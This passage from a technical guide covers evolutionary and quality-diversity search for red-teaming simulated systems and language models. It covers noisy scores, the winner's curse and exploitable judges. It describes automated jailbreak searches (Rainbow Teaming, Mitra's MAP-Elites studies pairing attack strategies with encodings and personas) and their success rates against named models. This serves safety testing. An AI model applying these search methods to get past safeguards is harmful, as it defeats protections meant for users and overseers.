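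Averaging n independent runs divides the standard deviation of the noise by √n, so halving the noise takes four times as many runs. *Noisy Optimization* (2014) tested how many runs per candidate an evolutionary algorithm needs on a test problem. The typical search did best with 12, but a few searches still went badly wrong with 16, and the average over all searches was best with 20. These numbers will differ for other systems, but a tester who can run only one search can't count on it being typical, and so may need more runs per candidate than the typical search does.

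Kumar and colleagues met the same problem in their grid-world. Red's only goal was to lower Blue's score, and Red was scored on a scale where 1 meant that Blue scored nothing. When each constitution was run on two random seeds, Red reached 0.87 in generation 5 but fell to 0.51 by generation 30, as its rules came to include more productive activities that earned it nothing. With five seeds, Red stayed dangerous for all 30 generations and finished at 0.83. A longer search with two seeds reached 0.92 in generation 23 and was back down to 0.52 by generation 60.

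The researchers recommend at least five seeds because, they say, the language model tends to write helpful rules whatever its instructions, and noisy scores let these rules survive. The evidence is thin, since each result comes from a single search. In their other environment, a game in which players pay into a shared pot, two seeds were enough to keep Red effective. That game offers only four kinds of action, so the model had fewer harmless ones to fall back on.

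A handwritten 20-line program that walked each Red agent to the nearest opponent and attacked eliminated every Blue agent by turn 8. It scored a perfect 1, which no evolved constitution matched. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the program controlled the agents directly, while the constitutions had to work through language models reading them. Even so, anyone relying on the evolved attacks alone would have underestimated how badly Blue could lose. A simple handwritten attack takes little effort to try, and the search should at least beat it.

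### Why the winner's score is too high

Picking the highest of many noisy scores picks good luck along with good candidates. Suppose 1,000 attacks all do exactly 50 points of damage, and the measurement noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10. Some attack will come out on top, with a measured score of about

50 + 3.24 × 10 = 82.

The factor 3.24 is the average maximum of 1,000 independent draws from a standard normal distribution. This average grows slowly with the number of candidates, from 1.03 for four to 1.77 for 16 and less than 5 for a million. If the tester reruns the winner on fresh seeds, its score will fall back to around 50.

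Real candidates differ, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the split. If true scores vary with standard deviation s and independent noise with standard deviation e, the genuine share of the winner's lead over the average candidate is

s² / (s² + e²).

If true damage and measurement noise each have a standard deviation of 10, the measured scores have a standard deviation of 14.1, and the best of 1,000 attacks scores about 46 points above the average. About 23 of those points reflect greater damage, and the other 23 are overstatement caused by selecting the highest noisy score.

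Hu and Tang measured this bias in programs that improve a language model's instructions, where the arithmetic is the same as for attacks. One such program, GEPA, evolves instructions and keeps those that score best on a set of test questions. With 16 test questions, GEPA's reported improvement on a question-sorting task was 38.8 percentage points, but the improvement on 600 questions it had never used was 19.2. On a task with bank customers' queries, the reported improvement was 18.8 points and the real improvement was 1.2. With 256 test questions, the reported and real improvements differed by at most 3 points.

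GEPA reused the same questions throughout, as a search does when it tests every candidate on the same seeds. Sharing seeds makes comparisons between candidates fairer, but a rerun of the winner has to use new seeds, because the old ones would reproduce any luck in its original score.

Testing on more questions made GEPA's reported gains more accurate but didn't make its instructions better. After 2,250 evaluations, the version with 16 questions had tried 91 sets of instructions, and the version with 256 had tried nine. Their real gains on the question-sorting task were similar, at 18.5 and 19.0 points, because the wider search made up for the noisier tests. A second program, MIPROv2, chose from nearly the same pool of instructions in either case, so it couldn't use a smaller question set to search more widely. It gained 5.8 points with the small set and 11.4 with the large one.

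This suggests splitting the budget. With 10,000 runs, a tester could give 1,000 candidates eight runs each, rerun the best 20 on 90 fresh seeds each, and spend the remaining 200 runs on the winner. If a single run has noise of 10 points, choosing among the 20 finalists can inflate the best score by about 2 points on average, and the last 200 runs remove that bias. Kumar and colleagues' results suggest that giving the first stage too few runs is risky, since a search that steers toward weak attacks produces no finalists worth rerunning.

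### Exploiting a flawed judge

Rerunning an attack with fresh random seeds corrects for lucky scores, but not for scores that are wrong in the same way every time. Such errors are a particular danger when no formula can measure the failure and a model has to judge it. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless output in 100, and one attack in 10,000 really works. Among 10,000 random candidates, the judge will flag about 100 false successes and one true one. An evolutionary search makes this worse because it breeds new candidates from those that score well, so it can easily produce more candidates that exploit a consistent mistake by the judge.

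Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, studied this in a setting where the truth is easy to check. Each task hid a short program made of six operations, such as "add 1" and "square". The search had to find a program that gave the same outputs, and a candidate's true quality was the share of eight examples it got right. The judge was a simple statistical model trained on 1,000 random programs of known quality. It never ran the programs, but estimated their quality from their length and the operations and pairs of operations they contained.

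At each step, the search made 16 mutations of its current program and moved to the one the judge scored highest. It ran for 250 steps on each of 40 tasks. Within about 15 steps, it had pushed the judge's score as high as it would go, but true quality stayed at 0.18 for the rest of the run. When the same search used true quality as its score, it reached 0.87, so it was able to find better programs.

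They then refitted the judge every 25 steps of the search, each time running 25 of the programs the search had visited and adding the true results to the judge's training data. After 250 such checks, true quality had reached 0.30 and was still rising. Refitting removed the mistakes the search was exploiting, but the judge still used only surface features, so it remained far less useful than running the programs.

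A larger replication, with about ten billion possible programs, included an evolutionary attacker and another that detected each refit of the judge and moved to programs the researchers hadn't yet checked. Against a frozen judge, all the attackers ended with programs whose scores exceeded their true quality by 0.26 to 0.28. Refitting the judge cut the excess to between 0 and 0.04.

One of the tests that the researchers specified in advance failed. With the original step-by-step search, refitting the judge did not improve true quality (0.207 against 0.211). They traced this to a flaw in the search, which compared new candidates, scored by the refitted judge, with the score the current program had received before the refit. That old score was too high, so no candidate could beat it and the search stopped making progress. When they rescored the current program after each refit, true quality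 rose to 0.282. Anyone who changes a judge partway through a search should also rescore the surviving candidates.

Reddy M and Karmakar also tested language models as judges of real code. A model wrote up to 48 solutions to each short Python problem, and a judge picked the best without running them. When the weaker judge chose between two solutions, its pick had on average 84% of the quality of the better one. When it chose among 32, its pick had 73% of the quality of the best one. Nobody had tried to deceive the judge, but the larger sets contained more wrong solutions that happened to look right. A stronger judge's score fell only from 86% to 82%, which could be due to chance.

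### Defences

The best defence is to score attacks without a judge. If an attack aims to make an agent delete a file, a program can check whether the file is gone. The tests of MAStrike, which searches for hostile coalitions, similarly scored attacks by whether the system carried out a forbidden request.

**A second judge** can recheck the successes the first one reports. If it also errs once in 100 and its errors are independent, it cuts the 100 false successes above to about one. It has to stay outside the search, because including its score in the damage score would make the search favor outputs that fool both judges. Independent errors are also hard to get from two similar models. Reddy M and Karmakar trained a small language model to write programs, using a learned judge as the reward. With a frozen judge, the share of tests that the programs passed collapsed to 0.06. The share ended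 at 0.29 when they kept refitting the judge on another language model's scores, and at 0.40 when they refitted it on the results of running a tenth of the programs. Each figure comes from one training run, but the order makes sense, since the second model's scores were off by 0.32 on average.

A small model trained on true results cut a language-model judge's average error by 59% by adjusting its scores according to features of the code. Two easier fixes didn't help. Showing the judge a record of its past mistakes made its scores less accurate. Correcting its average leniency, for example by lowering all its high scores, can't help the search because the candidates stay in the same order.

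**Manual checks** are slow but catch mistakes that two models share. Researchers who attack language-model defences often read the winning attacks themselves, but they should also read a random sample of the outputs that the judge passed as harmless. While a false success wastes an hour of someone's time, a missed failure gives the search no reason to return to that kind of attack. If a sample of 50 contains no real failures, then probably fewer than 6% of the outputs the judge passed are real failures.

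**Held-out scoring** sets aside some seeds, tasks or questions until the search has finished. In Hu and Tang's self-improving programs, scoring the first and last versions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. This took about a tenth of the computation of a search with 16 questions. The remaining error is still as large as many of the gains, and the researchers estimate that detecting differences of a few points would take several hundred questions. If the tester adjusts the search after a disappointing result, the next check needs new questions.

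## Running an evolutionary search

Once the tester has an attack space, a way to store candidates and a damage score, the search itself is a short loop:

```
population ← random candidates, plus any known attacks
evaluate every candidate in population
repeat until the budget runs out or progress stops:
    children ← empty list
    repeat until there are enough children:
        choose two parents, favouring high damage scores
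        child ← crossover(parent 1, parent 2)
        child ← mutate(child)
        if child obeys the validity rules:
            evaluate child and add it to children
    population ← the best of population and children
rerun the best candidate on fresh seeds and report it
```

A random initial population spreads the search across the attack space. Its scores are worth checking before the search continues. If 100 random candidates all score the same, the search has started on a plateau, and a better way of scoring damage will help more than a longer run. The tester should also set aside any run in which the simulator itself crashed, because if such runs count as damage, selection will favor candidates that crash the simulator.

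Selection decides which candidates become parents. In a tournament, the program draws a few candidates at random and takes the best. Ranjeet and colleagues, who evolved tactics for slipping boats past a coastal patrol, instead gave candidates places among the parents in proportion to their scores. Proportional selection works badly when scores are bunched together, because a candidate that scores 1,010 gets hardly more places than one that scores 1,001. A tournament avoids this problem because it depends only on which score is higher, not on the size of the difference.

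Crossover has to produce valid candidates. If the shop's search joins the first five discount codes of one sequence to the last five of another, the child may contain the same code twice. The search can instead copy the first five codes from one parent and fill the remaining places with the second parent's codes in order, skipping any already used. Crossover only rearranges what the population already contains, so a code that is missing from every sequence has to be introduced by mutation.

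In the pseudocode, parents compete with their children for places in the next population, so the best recorded score never falls. Ranjeet and colleagues kept only the best candidate and replaced the rest of the population each generation. When scores are noisy, a candidate that scored well by luck can survive for many generations under either scheme. Ranjeet and colleagues' searches with five boats reached scores close to 30, but the evolved plan averaged 28.3 over 50 further runs. Rerunning the survivors in each generation and averaging all their results removes much of the luck.

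Unlike a search for any failure, which can stop at the first one, a search for the worst failure has no natural end. Testers usually stop it when the budget runs out or the best score has not improved for, say, ten generations. The patrol-boat searches converged within 20 of their 50 generations, so roughly 12,000 of the 20,000 simulated runs in each search added little.

Such runs are often better used for a restart, a new search from a new random population. If one search has a 30% chance of finding the worst attack, five independent searches have an 83% chance of finding it at least once. Restarts also show how much the result depends on luck. Ranjeet and colleagues ran every search 20 times. With two attacking boats, the final scores ranged from 5 to the maximum possible score of 6.

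### One generation by hand

The numbers in this example are invented. A tester wants to find a gust of wind that pushes a delivery drone off its landing pad. Each candidate has two numbers, the gust's speed (at most 12 metres per second) and its start time (in seconds after the drone begins its descent). The damage score is the distance in centimetres between the landing point and the centre of the pad, and a score over 100 is a failure.

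| Candidate | Gust speed (m/s) | Start (s) | Damage score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | 20 |
| B | 9 | 15 | 55 |
| C | 11 | 8 | 50 |
| D | 4 | 18 | 30 |

The first tournament draws A and C, and C wins. The second draws B and D, and B wins. Crossover swaps the parents' starting times, which gives (11, 15) and (9, 8). Mutation then adds a small random number to each value:

- E = (11.4, 14.2), which scores 85
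- F = (8.6, 8.9), which scores 35

The best four of the six candidates are E, B, C and F, so A and D drop out. After six evaluations, the best score has risen from 55 to 85 and the average from 39 to 56. E combines C's strong gust with B's late start. F got the weaker gust and the earlier start, and scored lower than either parent. Crossover breaks up good combinations as readily as it creates them, so the search relies on selection to keep the better candidates.

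### What 100,000 simulations buy

MITRE's early experiment shows how quickly a real search uses up its budget. Upton, Johnson and McDonald, in *Breaking Blue*, describe a simulated attack on a guarded building. Each candidate was one setting of the attackers' parameters. The search used tournaments and mutation but no crossover. It had 80 candidates in each generation, ran each one 50 times, took the average as its score, and continued for 25 generations:

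80 × 50 × 25 = 100,000 simulations.

That is at most 2,000 different candidates. Averaging 50 runs reduces the noise in each score to about a seventh of the noise in a single run. With ten runs per candidate, the same total number of runs would have covered 10,000 candidates, with a little over twice as much noise in each score. It would also have allowed five separate searches, each with 40 candidates, 20 runs per candidate and 25 generations.

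If one simulation takes a second, 100,000 of them take about 28 hours on one processor. The 4,000 runs within a generation don't depend on each other, so a large computer can do them all at once. But each generation can start only after the previous one finishes, so a tester with many processors and little time may prefer a larger population and fewer generations.

Two other military searches divided their budgets differently:

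| Search | Candidates per generation | Runs per candidate | Generations | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE, guarded building | 80 | 50 | 25 | 100,000 |
| Ranjeet and colleagues, coastal patrol | 20 | 20 | 50 | 20,000 |
| Decraene and colleagues, anchored ships | 100 | 30 | 200 | 600,000 |

These are the costs of a single search. Decraene and colleagues ran theirs six times, which makes 3.6 million simulations for one scenario.

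The results of every run are worth saving, as well as their average. Barry and Koehler (2004), also at MITRE, argue in *Simulation in Context* that running simple models many times is useful because it shows decision-makers the possible outcomes, especially the outliers, as well as the most likely one.

The MITRE team found that varying only the agents' parameters limited the plans the search could produce. They proposed letting the search change the agents' structure too, an approach Decraene and colleagues later applied to the routes of attacking boats.

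### Settings and their symptoms

Four settings cause most of the trouble, and each leaves recognisable signs in the search's records.

| Setting | Symptom if too low | Symptom if too high |
|---|---|---|
| Population size | Candidates soon look alike, and repeated searches end at different scores | Scores are still rising when the budget runs out |
| Selection pressure | The population's average score hardly rises | One candidate's descendants take over within a few generations |
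| Mutation size | Children score almost the same as their parents, and the search settles on the nearest local optimum | Children score no better than random candidates |
| Runs per candidate | The winner's score collapses on fresh seeds | The search tries few candidates, and extra runs hardly change their ranking |

Selection pressure is the advantage that good candidates have in becoming parents. In tournament selection, it increases with the number of candidates in each tournament. If a population of 80 evolves by copying the winners, without crossover or mutation, the best candidate's copies fill almost the whole population after about nine generations with tournaments of two, and after three with tournaments of eight. Once the candidates are nearly identical, crossover produces little that is new, and the search depends on mutation.

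The right mutation size changes during a search, because large mutations help to find a promising region and small ones help to explore it. Upton, McDonald and colleagues (2017), in *Invoking “ARTeMIS”*, adjust the size with the "1:5 rule". If more than a fifth of mutations improve on the parent, the steps are probably too small and the program enlarges them. If fewer do, it shrinks them. The rule can fail on a plateau where only a large mutation could improve the score, because the program keeps shrinking its steps.

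A larger population can partly offset strong selection, because copies of a successful candidate take longer to fill it. If repeated searches end with different results, weaker selection is worth trying before a larger population because it takes less compute. Even with good settings, ordinary selection eventually favours one kind of attack. A search that has to return several kinds can use a quality-diversity method, which keeps the best candidate of each kind in an archive.

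### The Singapore experiments

Singapore's DSO National Laboratories developed a framework called Automated Red Teaming, which combines evolutionary algorithms with simulated battles. In an urban combat experiment, the search improved the Red force's survivability by 27% by changing only its behavioural settings, without giving it better weapons or extra troops.

In *Team 7*, Lee and Ang (2006) used the framework on a related urban scenario and published more detail. A Blue armoured company had to clear a route through a densely built-up area, where Red tanks, armoured vehicles and rocket gunners lay in ambush and reinforcements waited. To raise Blue's losses and lower Red's, the search chose 21 settings for Red, such as how aggressive each type of vehicle was, how closely it kept to its group and how well it hid. The table shows average losses for three versions of the Blue company against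 44 Red units.

| Blue company | Blue losses before | Blue losses after | Red losses before | Red losses after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly tanks (19 vehicles) | 5.4 | 6.7 | 29.4 | 23.4 |
| Balanced (17 vehicles) | 8.8 | 11.1 | 31.1 | 25.9 |
| Mostly indirect fire (14 vehicles) | 8.8 | 12.1 | 28.6 | 22.0 |

Red did better on both measures every time. The number of Red survivors rose by 40% to 43%, but the same results amount to a fall of 17% to 23% in Red's losses. Percentages like these, including the 27%, also depend on how good the starting plan was. A search that improves a poor plan by 40% may have found only what an experienced officer would have suggested.

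Some of the evolved settings are obvious. The ambushing vehicles' stealth ended between 92 and 97 on a scale that went up to 99, and Lee and Ang mention no drawback to high stealth. Other settings would have been harder to guess. Red's reinforcement tanks did best when they spread out, whichever company they faced. The ambushing armoured vehicles did best by moving together against the company with the most tanks, but by moving apart against the other two.

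Lee and Ang looked at a cluster of the best candidates instead of a single winner, which gives a hint of which settings matter. Against the company with the most tanks, stealth didn't vary within the cluster, while the individual aggression of the ambushing vehicles varied by about 87 points either way on a scale from −100 to 100. Aggression therefore probably mattered little. The lack of variation in stealth is weaker evidence that stealth mattered, because an unimportant setting can also become uniform if every survivor descends from the same parent.

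### CMA-ES

CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, learns the size and direction of its mutations as it goes. It works on candidates that are vectors of n numbers, like the drone's gusts, and Corso and colleagues report that falsification tools have used it without modification. Instead of breeding a population, it maintains a normal distribution and draws every new candidate x from it. Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, writes this as

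x ~ m + σ N(0, C),

which is the same as drawing x from N(m, σ²C). The vector m is the centre of the distribution and σ is the overall step size. The covariance matrix C gives the cloud of candidates its shape. The search usually starts with a round cloud, and after each generation it updates all three.

**The centre m** moves to a weighted average of the better half of the candidates. With six candidates, Hansen's default weights are about 64% for the best, 28% for the second and 8% for the third. If CMA-ES had drawn the six gusts in the worked example, it would average E, B and C:

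- speed: 0.64 × 11.4 + 0.28 × 9 + 0.08 × 11 ≈ 10.7 m/s
- start: 0.64 × 14.2 + 0.28 × 15 + 0.08 × 8 ≈ 13.9 s

The next six candidates would scatter around that point.

**The matrix C** stretches the cloud in directions that have recently produced good candidates. Suppose stronger gusts do the most damage when they start later. The best candidates then lie along a diagonal, and changing only the strength or only the start time makes the attack worse. As C adapts, the round cloud becomes a narrow ellipse along the diagonal, so most new candidates change both together. Hansen notes that this can reduce the number of evaluations needed by orders of magnitude when variables interact or have very different scales.

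**The step size σ** depends on the path that m has taken. If m's recent steps point in similar directions, fewer, longer steps could have covered the same ground, so σ grows. If the steps cancel each other out, σ shrinks. The program distinguishes these cases by comparing the length of the path with the length expected if selection were random.

Hansen's default number of candidates per generation is 4 + 3 ln n, rounded down, where n is the number of values being optimized. This gives six candidates for two values and only 17 for a hundred. Larger populations converge more slowly but are better at avoiding local optima. Hansen recommends independent restarts with a larger population each time, so that the search starts with the setting that needs the least compute.

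CMA-ES uses only the ranking of the candidates, so multiplying the damage score by ten or taking its logarithm doesn't affect the search. Mismatched units are still a problem in the simulated car test, because changing the unit of speed could change the ranking.

The method can also end at a local optimum, and its step-size rule works poorly when scores are very noisy. Its learning rates for C fall roughly as 1/n², because a matrix for 100 numbers has 5,050 separate entries to learn. It can't directly search sequences of discount codes or pieces of text, because they have no meaningful average.

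### Evolving programs

Genetic programming evolves programs and formulas stored as trees. A description of dangerous gusts might be "speed above 9 and start after 12 seconds", with "and" at the top of the tree and one condition on each branch. Mutation replaces a branch with a new random one, and crossover swaps a branch with one from another tree. If a second candidate contains "the gust lasts at least three seconds", crossover can replace "start after 12 seconds" with that condition.

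Trees tend to grow as they evolve, because extra branches often do no harm. For example, "speed above 9 and speed above 8" means the same as "speed above 9" but takes longer to read. Testers usually limit the size of the tree or subtract a small penalty from its score for each branch, which also keeps the results easy to understand.

In grammatical evolution, the tester writes a grammar, which is a set of rules for building an attack. This can ensure that every candidate is valid. For example, the rules might say that an attack has one or more steps, each of which is "flood a server", "scan a server" or "wait". The search stores each attack as a list of whole numbers, and each number selects one of the options that the rules allow at that point. Hemberg, Erb Lugo and colleagues (2018) use this method in *Grammatical Evolution with Coevolutionary Algorithms in Cyber Security* to evolve denial-of-service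 attacks, which overload a network, together with defences against them.

The drawback is low locality. If a mutation changes the first step from "wait" to "flood a server", the next number now chooses the server instead of the next step, and the meaning of every later number may change too. Mutations near the end of the list disrupt the attack much less.

### Language models as mutation operators

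Random edits to text or code usually produce nonsense, so a language model can make the edits instead, while the rest of the loop stays the same. The program gives the model a parent, its damage score and an instruction such as "write a variant that keeps the same approach but changes the excuse". For crossover, it supplies two parents and asks the model to combine them. The search then evaluates the new text like any other candidate, so an edit can succeed even if the model's reasoning for it was wrong.

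The instruction to the model sets the mutation size. "Reword one sentence" is a small step and "try a different approach" is a large one. The program can check whether the model complied by comparing the scores of children and parents, as with any other mutation. The program can also give the model information that a random mutation can't use. If a log shows that a payment agent refused a request because the invoice number was missing, the model can add one, while a random search would find this fix only by chance.

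A language model's proposals are far from random, however, and this creates several problems.

- The model returns to familiar ideas, so a population can fill with the same attack in different words. Comparing new candidates with old ones and rejecting near-copies helps, as does starting from varied parents.
- Some attacks are strings that no fluent writer would produce. A model that writes only sensible English may never propose them, however long the search runs. Mixing in some random edits keeps them within reach.
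- The model may refuse to write an attack or may quietly weaken it, as in the grid-world tests by Kumar and colleagues.
- Each proposal costs money and time. When an evaluation takes a millisecond, a thousand random mutations may achieve more than one thoughtful edit. When it takes an hour, the cost of the edit hardly matters.

The tester should record the model's version, the instructions and every output. Random mutations can be reproduced from a seed, but a commercial model may change or disappear before anyone repeats the search.

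### When another method fits better

Evolutionary algorithms are a reasonable default when the damage score is rugged and the tester can run thousands of evaluations. Other methods do better when the tester can use a more specific feature of the problem.

**Hill climbing** works well when the score is smooth and quick to compute. It keeps one candidate, tries a small change and accepts it if the score rises. On a smooth slope, almost any small step gives useful guidance, so maintaining a population wastes evaluations. If there are several peaks, the tester can restart from many random points. Simulated annealing is a variant that sometimes accepts a worse candidate to escape a local optimum. It does so with probability exp(−β × loss), where the loss is the drop in score and β usually rises during the search. With β = 0.1, it has about a 37% chance of accepting a gust that moves the drone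 10 centimetres less than the current one.

**Bayesian optimisation** suits very slow evaluations, such as a simulation that takes a day. It uses all the results so far to build a statistical model that predicts the damage score and how uncertain each prediction is. It then tests a candidate whose predicted score is either high or very uncertain. Choosing each candidate can take minutes, which is worthwhile if it saves a day-long simulation. Corso and colleagues note that the usual models, Gaussian processes, scale poorly with the number of variables and test results.

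**Tree search** suits attacks made of many sequential moves because it can reuse a good beginning. If a simulated car comes close to a crash after 30 seconds, the program can save the simulation's state and try hundreds of continuations from it. An evolutionary algorithm would normally simulate the first 30 seconds again for every child. One popular version of tree search, the rapidly exploring random tree, repeatedly picks a random target state, finds the nearest state it has already reached and looks for a disturbance that leads from there towards the target. This spreads the tree into unexplored situations. The simulator must be able to return to a saved state or replay a run exactly, which is difficult if the tester can't control its randomness.

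**Reinforcement learning** also suits long sequences, because it learns a policy for choosing the next move from the current situation instead of storing the whole attack. This lets the attacker respond when the system under test does something unexpected. Corso and colleagues add that it handles random environments naturally and can work with a simulator that only resets and steps forward. But it may need very many runs, and its training can be unstable.

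**Gradient methods** suit systems whose internals are available. In a neural network, one backward pass calculates how a small change in each input number would affect the score. A black-box search that changed 1,000 numbers one at a time would need 1,001 evaluations to estimate the same thing. But every step from candidate to score has to be differentiable, and many simulators and logical safety rules contain abrupt switches that aren't. Text is also difficult because a word can't be changed by a small amount, only replaced with another word. Attackers with access to a language model's weights therefore often use gradients to suggest promising word changes, then run the model to see which work.

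## Finding many different attacks instead of one

A search for the worst attack often ends with many variants of one attack. Suppose the shop's checkout has two faults. One pair of codes stacks and can cost the shop £19, and a rounding error in the percentage codes can cost it £11. Once a sequence that loses £19 appears, its offspring score 17 or 18 and replace the sequences that exploit only the rounding error. The owner ends up with 100 money-losing sequences that all contain the same pair. After the programmers fix that pair, the shop can still lose £11 on a basket through the rounding error.

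Restarting the search doesn't reliably help, because if the first fault is easier to find than the others, most new searches will find it again. Mouret and Clune (2015) note in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* that searches tend to converge early on one or a few solutions, even with methods to increase diversity, such as raising the mutation rate when progress stalls.

A tester who wants to repair the system needs the whole range of weaknesses, because an attacker needs only one that remains.

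### How MAP-Elites works

The best-known quality-diversity method is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune presented as a general tool for science and engineering. An engineer could use it to find the fastest robot for every combination of height and weight. It works as follows:

1. Choose a few descriptors, which are features that distinguish one kind of candidate from another.
2. Divide each descriptor into ranges. Every combination of ranges is a cell in the archive.
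3. Evaluate some random candidates and keep the best one in each cell.
4. Pick a stored candidate at random and vary it by mutation or crossover.
5. Run the system on the child and record its damage score and descriptors.
6. If the child's cell is empty or holds a lower score, store the child there. Otherwise discard it. Return to step 4 until the budget runs out.

For the shop, one descriptor could be the number of percentage codes in the sequence, and the other could be the position of the code that takes off the most money. Dividing each descriptor into three ranges gives nine cells. The table shows the damage scores in an invented archive. A score above zero means the shop loses money.

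| Percentage codes | Largest discount at codes 1–3 | At codes 4–7 | At codes 8–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | −12 | 4 | empty |
| 4–6 | −20 | 19 | −3 |
| 7–10 | empty | −8 | −15 |

**First update.** The program picks the sequence that scores 19 and swaps two of its codes. The child scores 15 and belongs in the same cell as its parent. The program discards the child because the parent scores higher, even though no other sequence in the archive does.

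In the second update, the program picks the sequence that scores −3 and replaces a fixed-sum code with a percentage code. The new sequence has seven percentage codes, its largest discount still comes late, and the checkout charges £58. Its score of 2 beats the −15 in the bottom right cell, so the program stores it there.

MAP-Elites keeps the weaker child because it is the best of its kind so far, whereas an ordinary search would have selected the one that scored 15.

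The second child came from a parent in another cell, and such moves between cells can make the search more efficient. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for each cell than separate searches did. They also note that the method is unnecessary if a tester can set the descriptors directly, because a program can then go through the cells one by one.

### What coverage measures

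Coverage is the number of filled cells divided by the total number of cells. The shop's archive has filled seven of its nine cells, so its coverage is 78%. Only three of those seven hold attacks that lose the shop money, so a report should also give the share of cells that contain failures. The highest score in the archive is a poor measure of range. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025), which applies the method to language models, omits the highest score because a single successful attack already brings it close to the maximum.

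An empty cell in the archive may mean that no candidate has that combination of features, or that one exists and the search missed it. The archive alone isn't enough to tell which.

Coverage also depends on the descriptors a person chose. If the shop's owner classified sequences by the first letter of the first code, a search could fill every cell without finding a second fault. Even sensible descriptors may not separate the faults, since all three money-losing sequences in the table could contain the same pair of codes. *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (2018) found that the best solutions in different cells often share many traits, even when the solutions look very different. This helps the search because a good candidate in one cell is a useful parent for another, but it also means that a full archive may contain closely related attacks.

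More descriptors would separate more kinds of attack, but the number of cells grows exponentially. If each descriptor is divided into three ranges, two descriptors give nine cells and ten give 59,049. *Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations to Scale Up the Multi-dimensional Archive* (Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret, 2016) replaces the grid with a fixed number of regions spread over the descriptor space. This keeps the archive manageable, but each region covers a wider variety of candidates.

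### Rainbow Teaming

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to apply quality-diversity search to attacks on language models. Its archive had 100 cells, one for each combination of ten risk categories, such as fraud, and ten attack styles, such as role play. Each cell held one prompt.

The program chooses a cell for the new prompt before creating it, favouring cells whose current prompts are weak. A language model then rewrites a stored prompt twice, once to fit the chosen cell's risk category and once to fit its style. The system under test answers the new prompt, and a judge model compares that answer with the one the cell's current prompt produced. The program stores whichever prompt produced the more harmful answer in the cell. Samvelyan and colleagues preferred comparisons to numerical scores because a score on a fixed scale soon reaches its maximum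 and can't reflect further improvement.

After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the archives for Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B produced unsafe answers, as judged by GPT-4. The search did worse when it either wrote every prompt from scratch or only varied prompts within their own cells, so reusing old attacks and moving them between cells both seem to help. Rainbow Teaming also beat PAIR, a method that refines attacks on one request at a time, on 100 specific harmful requests. Both methods used the same model to write prompts, but Rainbow Teaming succeeded on 41 requests with 1,000 prompts, while PAIR succeeded on 11 with 2,000. Under a stricter classifier, these counts fell to seven and one.

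The program places each rewritten prompt in the cell it was written for, even if the model failed to change the style as instructed, so an old attack can fill a new cell. To prevent this, a filter removed about 24% of rewritten prompts because their wording was too close to that of their parent prompts. Without the filter, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but the collection was less useful because the search reused effective prompts across many cells. Repeated text compresses well, and a standard compression program could shrink the unfiltered archive to about a sixth of its size, compared with a third for the filtered one.

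Meta later used the method to find adversarial prompts for Llama 3, according to *Quality Diversity Algorithms*, a page from LORIA, the French laboratory where a co-inventor of MAP-Elites works.

### Across models and model generations

Two studies from June 2026 use MAP-Elites to compare models. In *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, Mitra (2026) attacked GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Devstral-small-2, a coding model without dedicated safety training. Each candidate attack combined one of six strategies, an optional second strategy, one of six encodings (ways of disguising the text, such as a simple cipher) and a persona. The archive sorted candidates into 216 cells by main strategy, encoding and prompt length.

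The judge was a program that looked for phrases typical of refusals. It gave a full score for compliance, 0.4 for an ambiguous answer and zero for a refusal. When Mitra checked 50 answers by hand, the judge had misclassified about 12% of them, mostly by marking ambiguous answers as refusals. Every attack used the same vague placeholder instead of a specific harmful request. A high score therefore shows that a model didn't refuse, but is little guide to how much harm its answer could do.

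Most searches had a budget of 900 evaluations (30 generations of 30 candidates) and filled 36 of the 216 cells. Every strategy worked on Devstral. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini were each vulnerable to a few combinations, usually of a strategy and an encoding, with top scores of 0.8. Every strategy scored at most 0.4 on Claude. Mitra notes that this left the search with no score gradient to follow, so the result is weak evidence of robustness.

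The study did not compare MAP-Elites with any other search method. Six main strategies, seven options for the second strategy (including none) and six encodings make only 252 combinations, before counting personas. With 900 evaluations, a program could have tried each combination three times.

In the second study, *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) attacked four generations of Google's open-weight Gemma models. Each candidate attack combined one of six strategies, one of six encodings and one of 400 harmful requests in seven categories. Mitra ran three searches per model. Each search ran for 200 generations and evaluated 50 candidates in each. An eight-billion-parameter language model judged whether each answer was a refusal, whether it was harmful and whether it was relevant.

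The table gives the share of stored attacks that produced a harmful answer, averaged over the three searches. The baseline sent each of the 400 requests once, without evolution.

| Model | Evolved archive | Plain requests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 (7B) | 21.3% | 5.2% |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 19.0% | 5.2% |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 33.7% | 11.3% |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 12.3% | 4.6% |

Gemma 3 did worse than Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 in every search. With three searches per model, a two-sided permutation test can't give a p-value below 0.10, so Mitra doesn't claim statistical significance. The models rank in the same order on the plain requests, which supports the result.

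The gap between the two columns doesn't show that evolution helped, because the archive stores the best attack found in each cell, while the baseline counts every request, including the weak ones. A fair baseline would draw 10,000 random candidates and keep the best in each cell, which would also raise its success rate.

The stated attack space is also small:

6 strategies × 6 encodings × 400 requests = 14,400 candidates.

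The three searches on each model used 3 × 50 × 200 = 30,000 evaluations, more than twice as many as trying every candidate once. One evaluation per candidate would have been enough because Mitra ran the models at temperature 0, which makes them give nearly the same answer every time. A search took about four hours, which suggests that trying every candidate would have taken about six hours per model instead of twelve. These estimates assume that the three stated components determine the whole prompt. If the program also varied a second strategy, as in the first study, there would be 100,800 candidates, and trying them all would take more evaluations than the searches did.

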